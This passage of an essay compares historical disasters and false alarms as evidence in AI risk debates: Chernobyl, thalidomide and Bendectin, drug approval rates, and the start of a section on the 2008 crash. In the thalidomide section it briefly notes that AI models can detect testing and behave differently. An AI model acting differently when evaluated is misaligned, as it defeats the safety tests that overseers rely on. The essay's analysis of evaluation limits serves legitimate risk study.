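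The rest of the speech supports this caution. Wright was accepting a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France, and according to *Great Aviation Quotes*, he added that the shock of discovering his "inability as a prophet" had kept him from making any predictions since. He was joking at his own expense. *Time* gives the 1901 remark as "a thousand years" instead of fifty, which makes it hard to treat either number as an estimate. Wright had just come back from testing a glider that performed worse than he had hoped. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel to check the published figures on air pressure, which suggests they did not expect to wait fifty years.

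Ord also mentions a "staggering list" of eminent scientists who thought that heavier-than-air flight was impossible or decades away. He gives no examples, and the list that Yudkowsky links to has no sources. Aird looked up the first and last quotations on it and could confirm only the first.

*Overconfident Pessimism*, a post on LessWrong, links to six lists of failed negative predictions and recommends them to readers who are too sure that something cannot be done. The lists may help those readers, but they leave out every dismissal that proved right. Yudkowsky notes in *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* that scientists correctly doubted the spoon-bender Uri Geller and "hydrino theory", which promised energy from shrunken hydrogen atoms, but neither case makes much of an anecdote.

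### What the shared stories can prove

Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell probably picked these stories to suit their point, so the stories would have turned up whether experts are usually right or usually wrong. Aird also suspects that the three writers influenced one another, which would mean their choices are not independent samples. He wonders whether they use murky cases because clear ones are hard to find, but he calls this weak evidence and says he has not searched for clear ones. Szilard's letter to the Admiralty suggests that clearer cases exist, and that writers repeat the familiar ones mainly because they are familiar.

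Several commenters defended the stories. One argued that a forecast that prompts someone to disprove it is an excellent example of unpredictability, because Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to inspire a historic idea. Aird largely accepted this, and he was right to, because someone who relies on an expert's "never" is no better off if the expert's own words helped to prove it false.

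Another commenter said that a bad forecast and a good forecast in misleading words do the same harm. If experts say "remote" when they privately mean ten percent, the public cannot tell from their statements whether a technology is near. Aird answered that one can ask for a number, as Rabi did. This helps only if the expert agrees to give one, and Aird concedes that experts on advanced AI often have reasons not to. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The commenter said the debate would look very different if everyone knew that such a remark meant ten percent.

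A defence based on small samples fails. One reader pointed out that if you have no idea what a jelly baby weighs, weighing one from the packet tells you a great deal. That works because you take the sweet at random. If someone had picked out the heaviest, weighing it would tell you much less about the rest.

One commenter doubted that these forecasts were any more flawed than the average expert prediction of the twentieth century, and said critics had "too many degrees of freedom" to decide that a forecast was not serious. Yudkowsky had warned in 2013 that almost anything looks justifiable to someone who tries hard enough to find excuses. This objection is fair when applied to Jenkin's theory about Rutherford's motives and to the suggestion that Wright invented his story, but not to Fermi's ten percent, which is what Fermi said when Rabi asked him. The reactor's success does not refute a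 ten percent estimate, although Yudkowsky and Soares reject arguments in Fermi's defence on the ground that he was wrong. A better protection against excuses would be to decide what counts as a forecast before looking at the outcomes, and to apply the same rule to forecasts that came true.

The most useful reply came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on a study of sudden technological advances at the research group AI Impacts. He argued that selectively chosen cases can still be informative if they come from a small set. If there are only 100 important technologies, and two of them, nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, caught almost the whole world by surprise, then there is at least a 2% chance that another important technology will do the same. Aird agreed and said he would have included the point if he had thought of it.

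Aird's audit does not undermine this argument, which is about how surprised the world was rather than what Rutherford, Fermi or Wright said. However, the minimum percentage varies with the length of the list. Kokotajlo thought that both technologies might be in the top 20, which would raise the minimum to 10%, but a list of 1,000 would lower it to 0.2%. Secrecy also explains part of the surprise about nuclear weapons. Aird notes that even Harry Truman did not learn of the bomb project until he became president, and thought in 2020 that AI research was far more open. Kokotajlo replied that AI research might well become closed before the most important advances.

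Ord only asks people not to bet their lives on an expert's dismissal. A minimum of 2% is enough for that, but it is far below Yudkowsky's "very often". Supporting Yudkowsky's claim would require a list of technologies chosen without regard to how surprising they were, and a record of what experts had said about each one five years earlier. Kokotajlo suggested starting with the AI Impacts cases, which he thought less biased than the familiar stories, though his group had chosen them for breaking trends. Yudkowsky grants that some people who said powered flight was decades away were right at the time. He argues that a technology feels equally distant to most people whether it is two years away or fifty, and testing this would require forecasts made at both distances.

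Aird strongly agrees with Ord's warning about confident dismissals and thinks other arguments can support work on AI safety without these stories. He thinks the stories should substantially change a reader's mind only if the reader already believed that experts are almost certainly right, but he allows that many people do believe this.

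## Chernobyl and the record of nuclear power

Pessimists cite Chernobyl more often than any other disaster. It supports their case because engineers knew about the faults that destroyed the reactor and left them in place. It also supports their critics' case, because it was by far the deadliest accident in an industry that causes far fewer deaths than coal per unit of electricity.

### How the reactor exploded

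Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which water cools the fuel and graphite slows the neutrons so that they split more uranium. The water also absorbs some neutrons. When it boils, steam bubbles, called voids, replace it and absorb fewer neutrons, so more uranium splits, the power rises, and more water boils. A reactor that behaves this way has a positive void coefficient. In most Western reactors, the water also slows the neutrons, so the chain reaction dies down when water is lost.

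The fullest official account is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which engineers usually call INSAG-7 after the safety group that wrote it. It explains that the void effect, the change in reactivity when the core loses water, varied with the age of the fuel. Losing all the water would have damped the reaction in a core of fresh fuel. In a core with its normal working mix of fuel, it would have added four to five times the reactivity needed to turn a steady chain reaction into one that grows too fast to control. The design documents gave the void coefficient as negative in both conditions, meaning that losing water would damp the reaction.

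On 25 April 1986 the operators began reducing power for a planned shutdown, during which they meant to test whether a turbine spinning down without steam could drive the cooling pumps until the backup generators started. The test called for 700 megawatts of heat, about a fifth of full power. After about 11 hours at half power, the operators resumed the reduction, and at 12:28 a.m. the power fell sharply to 30 megawatts. The first Soviet account blamed an operator for the drop, but a later Soviet commission could not find the cause.

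By then xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core and was suppressing the reaction. To compensate, the operators pulled out nearly all the control rods, which also absorb neutrons. They could restore power to only 200 megawatts, but they went ahead with the test. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but the equipment that calculated this number was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result. The operators probably did not know how far below the minimum they were.

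The test began at 1:23 a.m. Four of the eight pumps slowed down with the turbine, so less water flowed through the core and more of it boiled. About half a minute later the operators triggered the emergency shutdown, which sent the rods back in. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing part, with water beneath the graphite. As the rods came down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and the reaction there sped up before any absorber arrived. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. The power surged and fuel channels burst. The space around the core could withstand only two channels bursting at once, and the steam lifted the 2,000-tonne cover off the core, breaking the remaining channels.

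INSAG-7 calls the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" and adds that a failed pump or a burst pipe could have set off almost the same accident.

Gale (2026), in *Chernobyl at 40 years*, recalls that the authorities then hid the details until radiation sensors at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the cloud. Buses did not begin taking people out of Pripyat, the town next to the plant, until about 36 hours after the explosion. The order to clear everyone within 30 kilometres came only on 2 May, according to *A comparative assessment of major international disasters*. For many children outside that zone, the most harmful delay was in stopping them from drinking milk from cows that had eaten grass contaminated with iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland.

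### What the engineers already knew

At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the accident on operators who had broken a series of rules. The IAEA's safety group found this plausible and repeated it in its first report. According to Nuclear Engineering International, nuclear professionals elsewhere agreed with the emphasis on human error and stressed how much Chernobyl's RBMK reactor differed from Western ones.

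INSAG-7 retracted much of this. No rule had forbidden long operation below 700 megawatts or the use of all eight pumps. The chief engineer had authorised the operators to disconnect the emergency cooling system, and normal procedures required them to block one of the automatic shutdowns. INSAG-7 still faulted the operators, mainly for changing the test on the spot when they couldn't reach the planned power. But it now put more weight on the reactor's design, a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production, and a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry.

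It also described warnings that the industry failed to act on. An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 had shown that a local surge could damage an RBMK, but the staff at Chernobyl never learned what had caused it. A fuel failure at Chernobyl's own Unit 1 in 1982 pointed to further weaknesses. In 1983 engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered that inserting the control rods could raise the power. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about this and said he would change the design, but he didn't. Plans to stop operators from withdrawing the rods completely were never carried out either. Many in the industry believed that the conditions in which the fault mattered would never arise.

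The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported speculation that Soviet planners had knowingly given up some safety to save money on fuel, since more highly enriched uranium reduces the void effect but costs more. After the accident, the Soviet Union switched to more highly enriched fuel, put extra absorbers in the cores, and made the shutdown system faster.

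Chernobyl was a missed disaster rather than a true warning because the warnings stayed inside the industry. Anyone who counts only public predictions of harm would overlook it. The accident is also very good evidence for the pessimists' claim about how disasters happen, since experts found a fatal flaw, told one another about it, and did nothing because they could not imagine it mattering.

Chernobyl doesn't show how often people ignore warnings, because the flaws that engineers found and fixed rarely make the news. INSAG-7 notes that the American industry made far-reaching changes to its procedures and training after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and that the Soviet industry could have learned the same lessons but did not. This suggests that whether people ignore a warning depends heavily on the institutions that receive it. A pessimist who applies Chernobyl to AI therefore still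 has to show that AI companies resemble the Soviet nuclear ministry more than they resemble American utilities after 1979.

### Thirty deaths or twenty-seven thousand

Few people dispute the number of early deaths. *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2011), a review by the United Nations radiation committee (UNSCEAR), counts two workers who died in the immediate aftermath. Another 134 plant staff and emergency workers developed acute radiation syndrome, and 28 of them died of it. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* gives 31 early deaths because it adds a man who died of burns that morning.

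Thyroid cancers appeared later. By 2005 doctors had recorded 6,848 cases among people in the affected regions who were under 18 at the time of the accident, and 15 of them had died. By 2015 there were close to 20,000 cases. UNSCEAR's *Evaluation of Data on Thyroid Cancer* (2018) attributes only about a quarter of them to radiation, with a range from 7% to at least 50%. The rest reflect the ageing of the group, better diagnosis and greater awareness of the disease.

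Estimates of other cancer deaths come from models. *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (Cardis, Krewski and colleagues, 2018) gives three projections, each for a larger population. *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?* (Gronlund, 2011) gives an estimate for the whole world.

| Category | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 2 or 3 | Count |
| Acute radiation syndrome | 28 | Count |
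| Thyroid cancer, to 2005 | 15 | Count |
| Cancer among the 600,000 most exposed people | 4,000 | Projection |
| Cancer among about 6 million people, adding other contaminated areas | 9,000 | Projection |
| Cancer in Europe to 2065 | 16,000 (6,700 to 38,000) | Projection |
| Cancer worldwide, without thyroid cancer | 27,000 (12,000 to 57,000) | Projection |

The projections overlap, so adding them together would count some deaths twice. They differ mainly in whom they include. In most models, cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level, so a tiny dose spread over a huge population still yields many projected deaths. The average European received about 0.5 millisieverts from Chernobyl over twenty years, roughly what natural sources deliver in six months. Multiplying this by 570 million people gives a total population dose of 285,000 person-sieverts. At Gronlund's rate of 0.057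 deaths per person-sievert, that comes to about 16,000 deaths, in line with the projection by Cardis and colleagues. Her estimate of the worldwide dose, 465,000 person-sieverts, gives about 27,000.

Projected death tolls also depend on the assumed risk per unit of dose. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, publicised a projection of 40,000 deaths in Europe. The projection assumed a dose of 400,000 person-sieverts and 0.1 deaths per person-sievert, nearly twice the rate Gronlund used.

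UNSCEAR declines to project cancer deaths among people who received low doses, because it finds the uncertainties unacceptable. Its members point out that no study of adults has conclusively shown extra cancers at doses much below 100 millisieverts. Gale calls the predictions "fundamentally unverifiable". Future data are unlikely to settle the matter, because the projected deaths in Europe are about 0.01% of all cancer deaths, far too few to see in national statistics.

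A writer can truthfully say that Chernobyl killed about 30 people within months, or that the eventual toll is 27,000 under a standard model. Citing either figure without the other is also selective, and both supporters and opponents of nuclear power have an incentive to do it. Gronlund objects to the popular figure of 4,000 as selective because it leaves out most of the people who received some dose. But she also discounts a 2009 book by Yablokov and colleagues, who put the toll at more than 230,000, because it's hard to tell how they compiled their material.

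### Reactor-years and deaths per unit of electricity

Reactor accident rates are measured per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. The world total had reached 20,551 reactor-years by January 2026, according to the IAEA's database. Five large power reactors have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, after a tsunami knocked out their power. That is one damaged core for every 4,110 reactor-years. The world had 417 operating reactors in July 2026, according to the IAEA (2026), so at the historical rate one core would suffer severe damage about every ten years.

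That is more often than most people would guess, but the figure is uncertain. The three Fukushima reactors failed because of the same wave, so they arguably count as one accident, which brings the total to three, or one every 16 years. With only three events, a 95% confidence interval runs from one accident every six years to one every 80. A looser definition of core damage raises the rate. Between 1966 and 1980, fuel was damaged in two full-size commercial reactors at Saint-Laurent in France and in three smaller ones: Fermi 1 in Michigan, Lucens in Switzerland and Bohunice A1 in Czechoslovakia. Including them would double the number of reactors counted.

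The choice of denominator makes an even bigger difference for Chernobyl. It is the only accident of its severity in more than 20,000 reactor-years, but the world's fifteen RBMKs had run for only a little over 80 reactor-years combined when one exploded. Since then, modified RBMKs have run for more than 400 without a repeat. Anyone who judged the RBMK by the world's safety record in 1985 would have badly underestimated its danger. Today's reactors are safer than the RBMK of 1986, so using it to judge them overestimates their risk.

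Nuclear power's record is much more reassuring when measured by deaths per unit of electricity. The standard comparison, *Electricity Generation and Health* (Markandya and Wilkinson, 2007), estimates that European coal power kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours), mostly through air pollution, while gas kills about three and nuclear power fewer than 0.1.

The numbers above allow a rough estimate of Chernobyl's deaths per terawatt-hour of nuclear power. Reactors generated 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Executive Summary* (2026), or about 6.5 per reactor. Older reactors were smaller and stood idle more often, so 100,000 terawatt-hours is a reasonable guess for all nuclear generation to date. Chernobyl then adds 0.04 deaths per terawatt-hour if its toll is 4,000, and 0.27 if its toll is 27,000, which is still about a ninetieth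 of the rate for coal. Even the figure that Gronlund discounts would make nuclear power only about as deadly as gas. Published rates for wind and solar are a few hundredths of a death per terawatt-hour, so nuclear power ranks beside them or some way behind, depending on which projection one accepts.

Nuclear power can be safe even if core damage is fairly common, because reactors produce an enormous amount of electricity between accidents and most accidents kill few people. On the same rough figures, the world gets about 20,000 terawatt-hours for each damaged core. Coal plants would kill about 500,000 people producing that much, so nuclear power would be as deadly as coal only if each damaged core killed that many on average. Radiation from Three Mile Island killed few people, if any. At Fukushima the evacuation did far more harm than the radiation, and Japanese authorities attribute more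 than 2,000 deaths to its hardships.

### What fear of reactors cost in Germany

Overestimating a danger can also do harm. Within months of the Fukushima accident, Germany shut down eight of its 17 reactors, and it closed the last three in 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) used hourly data and a machine-learning model to estimate how power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity filled most of the gap, and that the additional air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. That is roughly 7,500 deaths over the study's period, 2011 to 2017, nearly half the number that Cardis and colleagues project for Chernobyl across all of Europe over eighty years.

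These deaths are statistical, like the later Chernobyl cancers, so it would be inconsistent to accept one estimate and dismiss the other merely because nobody can name the victims. Many Germans wanted the phase-out because they worried about nuclear waste as well as accidents. Giving up nuclear power would have caused far fewer deaths if Germany had shut its coal plants first.

Closing reactors killed people because coal replaced nuclear power. Optimists can fairly cite those deaths as a result of judging a technology by its worst accidents, but the deaths don't show that slowing down AI would be equally harmful. Whether caution about AI would lead to deaths also depends on what people would use instead and what they would have to do without.

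### What Chernobyl can support

Chernobyl is much better evidence about how an industry comes to ignore a known flaw than about how often dangerous technologies kill people. A pessimist who wanted to estimate a rate from the nuclear industry would have to use its whole record, which favours the optimists. The rate would also be hard to apply to AI, which has no agreed equivalent of a reactor-year. The unit could be a model, a training run or a year of use by a million people, and each would give a different answer.

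Pessimists can fairly reply that a reactor accident is bounded, because a core holds a limited amount of fuel and the explosion wrecks the arrangement that sustains the chain reaction. Most of the world's population was never in serious danger, and Chernobyl's other three reactors went back into service. The survivors could study the wreck, fix the remaining RBMK reactors and argue about the causes for forty years. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI would leave nobody to do any of this. If they are right, nuclear power's good record offers little reassurance about AI, because engineers achieved it partly by learning from disasters.

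That reply rests on a claim about AI that no number of reactor-years can confirm or refute, but it does make the ignored warnings more important. The Soviet industry had three chances to learn before a disaster, in 1975, 1982 and 1983, but it fixed the RBMK only after one had exploded. Optimists can cite Three Mile Island, where the American industry learned a great deal from an accident that killed few people, if any. The useful question for AI is therefore how developers respond to small failures, and their own records are better evidence of that than Chernobyl is.

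## Thalidomide and the record of drug approval

Drug regulators have a fuller record than nuclear regulators because they approve dozens of new products a year and monitor them afterwards. Thalidomide, the best-known disaster in that record, allows an unusual comparison because West Germans could buy it without a prescription for four years, while one official kept it off the market in the United States.

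### West Germany, 1957 to 1961

Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative called Contergan. Doctors soon found that it also relieved morning sickness. *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe, although some patients were already reporting nerve damage.

Thalidomide harms an embryo if the mother takes it between about 20 and 36 days after fertilisation, when many women don't yet know they are pregnant. It shortened or destroyed limbs and damaged eyes, ears and hearts. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* puts the number of affected children at about 5,000 in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide. Nobody knows how many pregnancies ended in miscarriage.

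Two doctors independently found that thalidomide caused birth defects. William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, reported in The Lancet in December 1961 that about one in five women who took the drug in early pregnancy had a severely malformed baby. The drug was already off the West German and British markets when his letter appeared. In Germany, the paediatrician Widukind Lenz compared mothers who had taken it with the general population. The James Lind Library's *Thalidomide* explains that doctors noticed the link because babies without limbs had been almost unheard of. Diethylstilboestrol, another drug given to pregnant women, caused a rare vaginal cancer in some of their daughters, and about two decades passed before a mother suggested the connection.

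*The History of Thalidomide* states that nobody gave thalidomide to pregnant animals before people took it. Within five months of the drug's withdrawal, researchers had produced malformations in rats and rabbits. Grünenthal maintains that it tested the drug by the standards of the time, and Vargesson says people still dispute which tests it ran. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026) objects that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats or mice, the usual laboratory animals, so animal tests would have missed the danger. The two accounts conflict on rats, but Vargesson also lists rabbits among the sensitive species. A company that tested only mice might well have missed the danger, but tests on pregnant rabbits would probably have revealed it.

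Since nobody publicised a warning about pregnancy before the children were harmed, thalidomide was a missed disaster in West Germany.

### Kelsey's delay

Grünenthal licensed the drug to the American company Richardson-Merrell, which applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in September 1960, as WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) recounts. It was one of the first applications the agency gave to Kelsey, a newly hired pharmacologist and doctor. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Kelsey objected and kept asking for better evidence.

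She had good reason to. Much of the evidence on patients was anecdotal, according to Hektoen International (2017), and the file contained no prospective trials and no studies of pregnant animals. In February 1961 she read a letter in the British Medical Journal suggesting that the drug might numb the hands and feet. She raised this with Merrell, which called her "fussy, stubborn, unreasonable". She still had not approved the drug that November, when news of the birth defects broke.

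The drug did reach some Americans. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, Merrell gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for what it called clinical trials, and the doctors passed them to about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of them pregnant. The FDA counted 17 affected births. US Thalidomide Survivors, a group that has found about 100 self-identified survivors, says that nine of the 17 mothers took American samples and eight got the drug abroad. It also says that the FDA missed dozens more cases.

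Even 100 is small compared with what might have happened. West German women had roughly four million babies while the drug was on sale, so 5,000 affected children is about 1.25 per thousand births. Americans were having more than four million babies a year. At the West German rate, one year on the market would have harmed about 5,000 American children.

How much credit Kelsey deserves is disputed. Hooper and Henderson (2024), in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, point out that the FDA learned of the birth defects at the same time as everyone else and would probably have approved the drug eventually. Helen Taussig, an American doctor who thought the rules too lenient, also believed that the American system would have let thalidomide through. Vargesson says Kelsey was concerned about pregnancy as well as nerve damage, but her stated reason for refusing was inadequate evidence. Hooper and Henderson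 also repeat a story from Solomon Steiner, who says he worked with Kelsey at a drug company after she left the FDA. According to Steiner, she stalled because she had lost some of Merrell's papers. The story is hard to believe because Kelsey stayed at the FDA until 2005, when she was 90.

The American outcome was therefore a success, since a rule and a careful official kept a real hazard small, but it also took some luck. Kelsey was right that the evidence was poor, and her delay lasted long enough for doctors in other countries to discover the harm. The case became famous only because other countries had sold the drug. If every regulator had refused it in 1960, nobody would have learned that it deformed babies, and Kelsey would have been remembered for keeping a popular sedative from people who couldn't sleep.

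### What the 1962 law changed

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices and misleading advertisements. His bill was losing momentum until the American press picked up the thalidomide story in July 1962, and Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments unanimously that October. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* lists the main changes. Companies now had to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked, obtain informed consent from the people they tested it on, and report serious side effects after it went on sale. The amendments also ended the 60-day rule, and a company could no longer sell a drug until the FDA had approved it.

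Hooper and Henderson call this a non sequitur. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, and the 1938 law already required drugs to be safe, so a rule about effectiveness had almost nothing to do with the disaster. They are right about the effectiveness rule, but the FDA drafted other provisions to prevent another thalidomide. Under the 1938 law, Kelsey could block the drug only by raising objections before each deadline, and a less stubborn reviewer could have let it onto the market by doing nothing. That law also let Merrell hand out millions of experimental pills, often to women who did not know they were part of an experiment.

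They also quote two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who think thalidomide would have passed even under the new law. Kennedy and Edwards say that the rodent strain needed to reveal the harm was not commonly used, and that the harm was too rare to show up in an application of average size. The second point looks wrong for women who took the drug in early pregnancy. If McBride's figure of one in five is roughly right, a record of 20 such births would have had a 99% chance of including at least one affected baby. Merrell's doctors gave the drug to at least 207 pregnant women, though many must have taken it too late for it to do harm. The company could have found the danger in its own trials if it had tracked the births.

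### How often approved drugs go wrong

For medicines, the denominator is all approved drugs, and the standard source is a 2017 JAMA study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues. The FDA approved 222 new drugs from 2001 to 2010, and the researchers followed them for an average of 11.7 years. Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval* reports that companies withdrew three of them for safety reasons. The FDA also issued 61 new boxed warnings, the most serious kind it puts on a label, and 59 safety communications.

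Three withdrawals out of 222 is 1.4%, but with so few withdrawals, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 4%. Pharmacy Times treats the 61 warnings as 61 different drugs, but some drugs had several. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026) reports that about a third of drugs had at least one of these safety actions. It also cites an older estimate that a new drug has a 20% chance of getting a boxed warning or leaving the market within 25 years.

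The rate is higher for drugs that the FDA approves quickly on preliminary evidence. Of 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020, two left the market for safety reasons and six received new boxed warnings, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. Including milder warnings, 69% had some later safety action. Patients with advanced cancer may reasonably accept a risk that few people would accept from a sleeping pill.

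Approved drugs seldom turn out to be bad enough to withdraw, but regulators quite often discover a serious risk after millions of people could have taken the drug. These risks are found late largely because the trials are small. The Hospitalist reports that most of the trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that it will kill no one in a trial of 1,000.

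On these numbers, a pessimist who cites thalidomide as a typical result of trusting the drug industry is wrong by a wide margin. But all 222 drugs had passed the tests that Congress required after thalidomide, so an optimist cannot use the 1.4% to show that untested products are usually safe.

### Bendectin, the false alarm

Merrell also sold Bendectin, a morning sickness pill that combined an antihistamine with vitamin B6. Women took it in as many as 33 million pregnancies. Parents of children with birth defects began to sue, and in 1983 the company, by then called Merrell Dow, stopped selling it.

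The evidence against Bendectin was very weak. McKeigue, Lamm and colleagues (1994), in *Bendectin and birth defects*, combined 27 studies and found that babies exposed in the first three months of pregnancy had 0.95 times the usual risk of a malformation (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.04). For missing or shortened limbs, the defect associated with thalidomide, the figure was 1.11, also within the range of chance.

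Brent (1995), in *Bendectin*, shows how a harmless drug could have appeared to cause birth defects. In 30 million pregnancies, about 10,000 babies would have limb defects and 240,000 would have heart defects even if no mother took anything. Lawyers could therefore have found as many children with limb defects among Bendectin users as thalidomide harmed worldwide, even if Bendectin caused none of those defects. Studies can also produce misleading links by chance. One that Brent reviews followed 31,564 newborns, checked 58 kinds of malformation and linked three of them to the drug, the number one would expect by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Brent testified for the defence in four Bendectin cases, so he was hardly neutral, but readers can check this arithmetic themselves.

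The two doctors who exposed thalidomide later testified on opposite sides, Lenz for the company and McBride for the families. The Independent's *Final ignominy for Australian hero of thalidomide scandal* reports that an Australian tribunal found in 1993 that McBride had faked experiments related to the drug, and that he lost his licence. His 1961 warning was correct and saved a great many children, but that did not make him right the second time. His case is a reason not to trust or dismiss a warning because of the speaker's record.

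The withdrawal of Bendectin also served as a rough experiment. If a quarter of pregnant women had been taking a drug that doubled the risk of malformations, the national rate should have dropped by a fifth once they stopped. Kutcher, Engle and colleagues (2003), in *Bendectin and birth defects. II*, compared American sales with records of specific birth defects from 1970 to 1992 and found no change that matched the withdrawal. American hospital admissions for severe sickness in pregnancy doubled. Neutel and Johansen (1995), in *Measuring Drug Effectiveness by Default*, found a smaller rise in Canada, of 37% in 1983 and 50% in 1984. They estimated the extra hospital costs from 1983 to 1987 at $73 million in the United States and $16 million in Canada, excluding lost work and the suffering of women who stayed at home.

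The FDA concluded in 1983 and again in 1999 that the combination of doxylamine and pyridoxine had not been withdrawn for safety reasons, according to *Maternal safety of the delayed-release doxylamine and pyridoxine combination*. In April 2013, the agency approved the same combination under the name Diclegis.

Two later findings complicate this history a little. *Vitamin B6 in nausea and vomiting of pregnancy* (2026) calls the combination's safety record favourable overall, but cites a large Quebec study that linked it to more malformations, including spina bifida. National statistics could miss a small effect, so the study deserves a follow-up, though it would have to outweigh 27 earlier ones. In MDedge's *Unpublished study on Bendectin prompts questions on hidden data*, the physician Navindra Persaud says he is not especially concerned about safety but doubts that the drug works. If he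 is right, the rise in admissions needs another explanation. Bendectin is still among the clearest false alarms in history. Unlike with Y2K, it is hard to argue that precautions prevented the harm, because tens of millions of women had taken the drug before it left the market.

### The price of slow approval

The economist Peltzman made the first careful attempt to estimate the cost of the 1962 law. In 1973 he found that approvals of new chemical drugs had run 61% below the number he would have expected without it. The raw counts fell by about as much, from roughly 42 a year between 1951 and 1962 to 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. He credited the law with keeping some useless drugs off the market, but concluded that consumers lost more than they gained. A summary of his result quoted by Healthcare Economist compares the net cost to a 5 to 10% tax on all prescriptions.

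Economists have argued about this since McGuire, Nelson and Spavins published a comment on it, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1975). Peltzman compared one country before and after a law, so other changes in the 1960s could have caused part of the drop. Perhaps chemists had already found the easy drugs. Henry Grabowski and two colleagues checked this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain. They found that new drugs per dollar of research had fallen in both countries, but about twice as steeply in the United States. This suggests that the law, or something else peculiar to America, did real damage but caused only part of the drop.

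Hooper and Henderson go much further, saying the law caused "six decades of lost lives" and a worse tragedy than thalidomide itself, but they do not estimate how many lives were lost. They infer that patients today may have about 60% fewer good new drugs, largely from Peltzman's comparison, which ended in 1970. They also blame the law for development costs that have risen by 7.5% a year since the 1970s. A single rule change could raise development costs once, but it doesn't explain why they kept doubling every ten years for decades, unless the FDA kept tightening its demands.

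They propose dropping the requirement to prove effectiveness, arguing that lawsuits already give companies a strong reason to avoid dangerous drugs. Merrell's two drugs for pregnant women, thalidomide and Bendectin, fit this argument poorly. No court convicted Grünenthal or anyone else over thalidomide, although distributors such as Distillers in Britain paid compensation. Lawsuits led Merrell to withdraw Bendectin, even though the company won 30 of 32 American cases.

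The harm from delay can still be enormous, and it is easy to overlook because nobody can name the patients whom an undeveloped drug would have saved. Reason's *Trends* (1973) accused the FDA of selective citation in advance, predicting that it would answer Peltzman with "anecdotes about FDA 'successes'". The Covid vaccines are stronger evidence of this harm than any case from the 1960s. Mulligan (2023), in *Peltzman Revisited*, finds that their fast approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. However, the makers had first tested them on tens of thousands of volunteers, and the FDA saved months by moving quickly once it had good evidence. This supports testing drugs faster but is a poor argument for skipping the tests.

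### Testing AI before release

Thalidomide supports the fairly specific rule that AI developers should have to show their products are safe before selling them, and that a regulator's silence should not count as consent. It is better evidence than most disasters because the drug did far less harm in the United States, which demanded more proof. But this is a single comparison, and chance also helped the United States.

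The thalidomide case is weaker support for delay by itself. Waiting protected American children because women elsewhere took the drug in the meantime, and the harm to their babies revealed the danger. A company can release an AI system worldwide in a day, and the catastrophe that pessimists fear would not be confined to one country. Regulators would therefore have to rely on tests, which must be able to detect the harm. Tests on pregnant rabbits could show within months what thalidomide did to embryos. A drug also acts the same way whether or not anyone is studying it, while an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and behave differently, so a good test result is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

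A pessimist who cites thalidomide to call for such tests should also cite Bendectin and Peltzman's estimate of what the testing cost. The pessimist should cite the 222 drugs too, partly because they make the proposal more demanding. About a third of them needed new safety action after passing their trials, so a regulator who tested AI models only before release would probably miss many of the models' dangers as well.

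## The 2008 crash and the record of financial crises

Regulators can test a drug by itself, but a bank's safety depends partly on what other banks are doing and on whether its lenders stay calm. In 2008 many institutions that had looked safe individually failed together. This case is clearly useful to AI risk pessimists, although the texts compared earlier rely on it much less than on Chernobyl. Economists have also counted banking crises and checked old forecasts against what happened, so the financial record, unlike the nuclear and drug records, includes a measure of how often warnings were right.

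### How the crash worked

In the early 2000s, American lenders made many subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit. Banks bundled these mortgages with other debts into securities, which they sold around the world. Many of the firms that held the securities paid for them with short-term loans from large investors, and some had to renew their loans every night. No government insured this money, but the investors thought it was quite safe.

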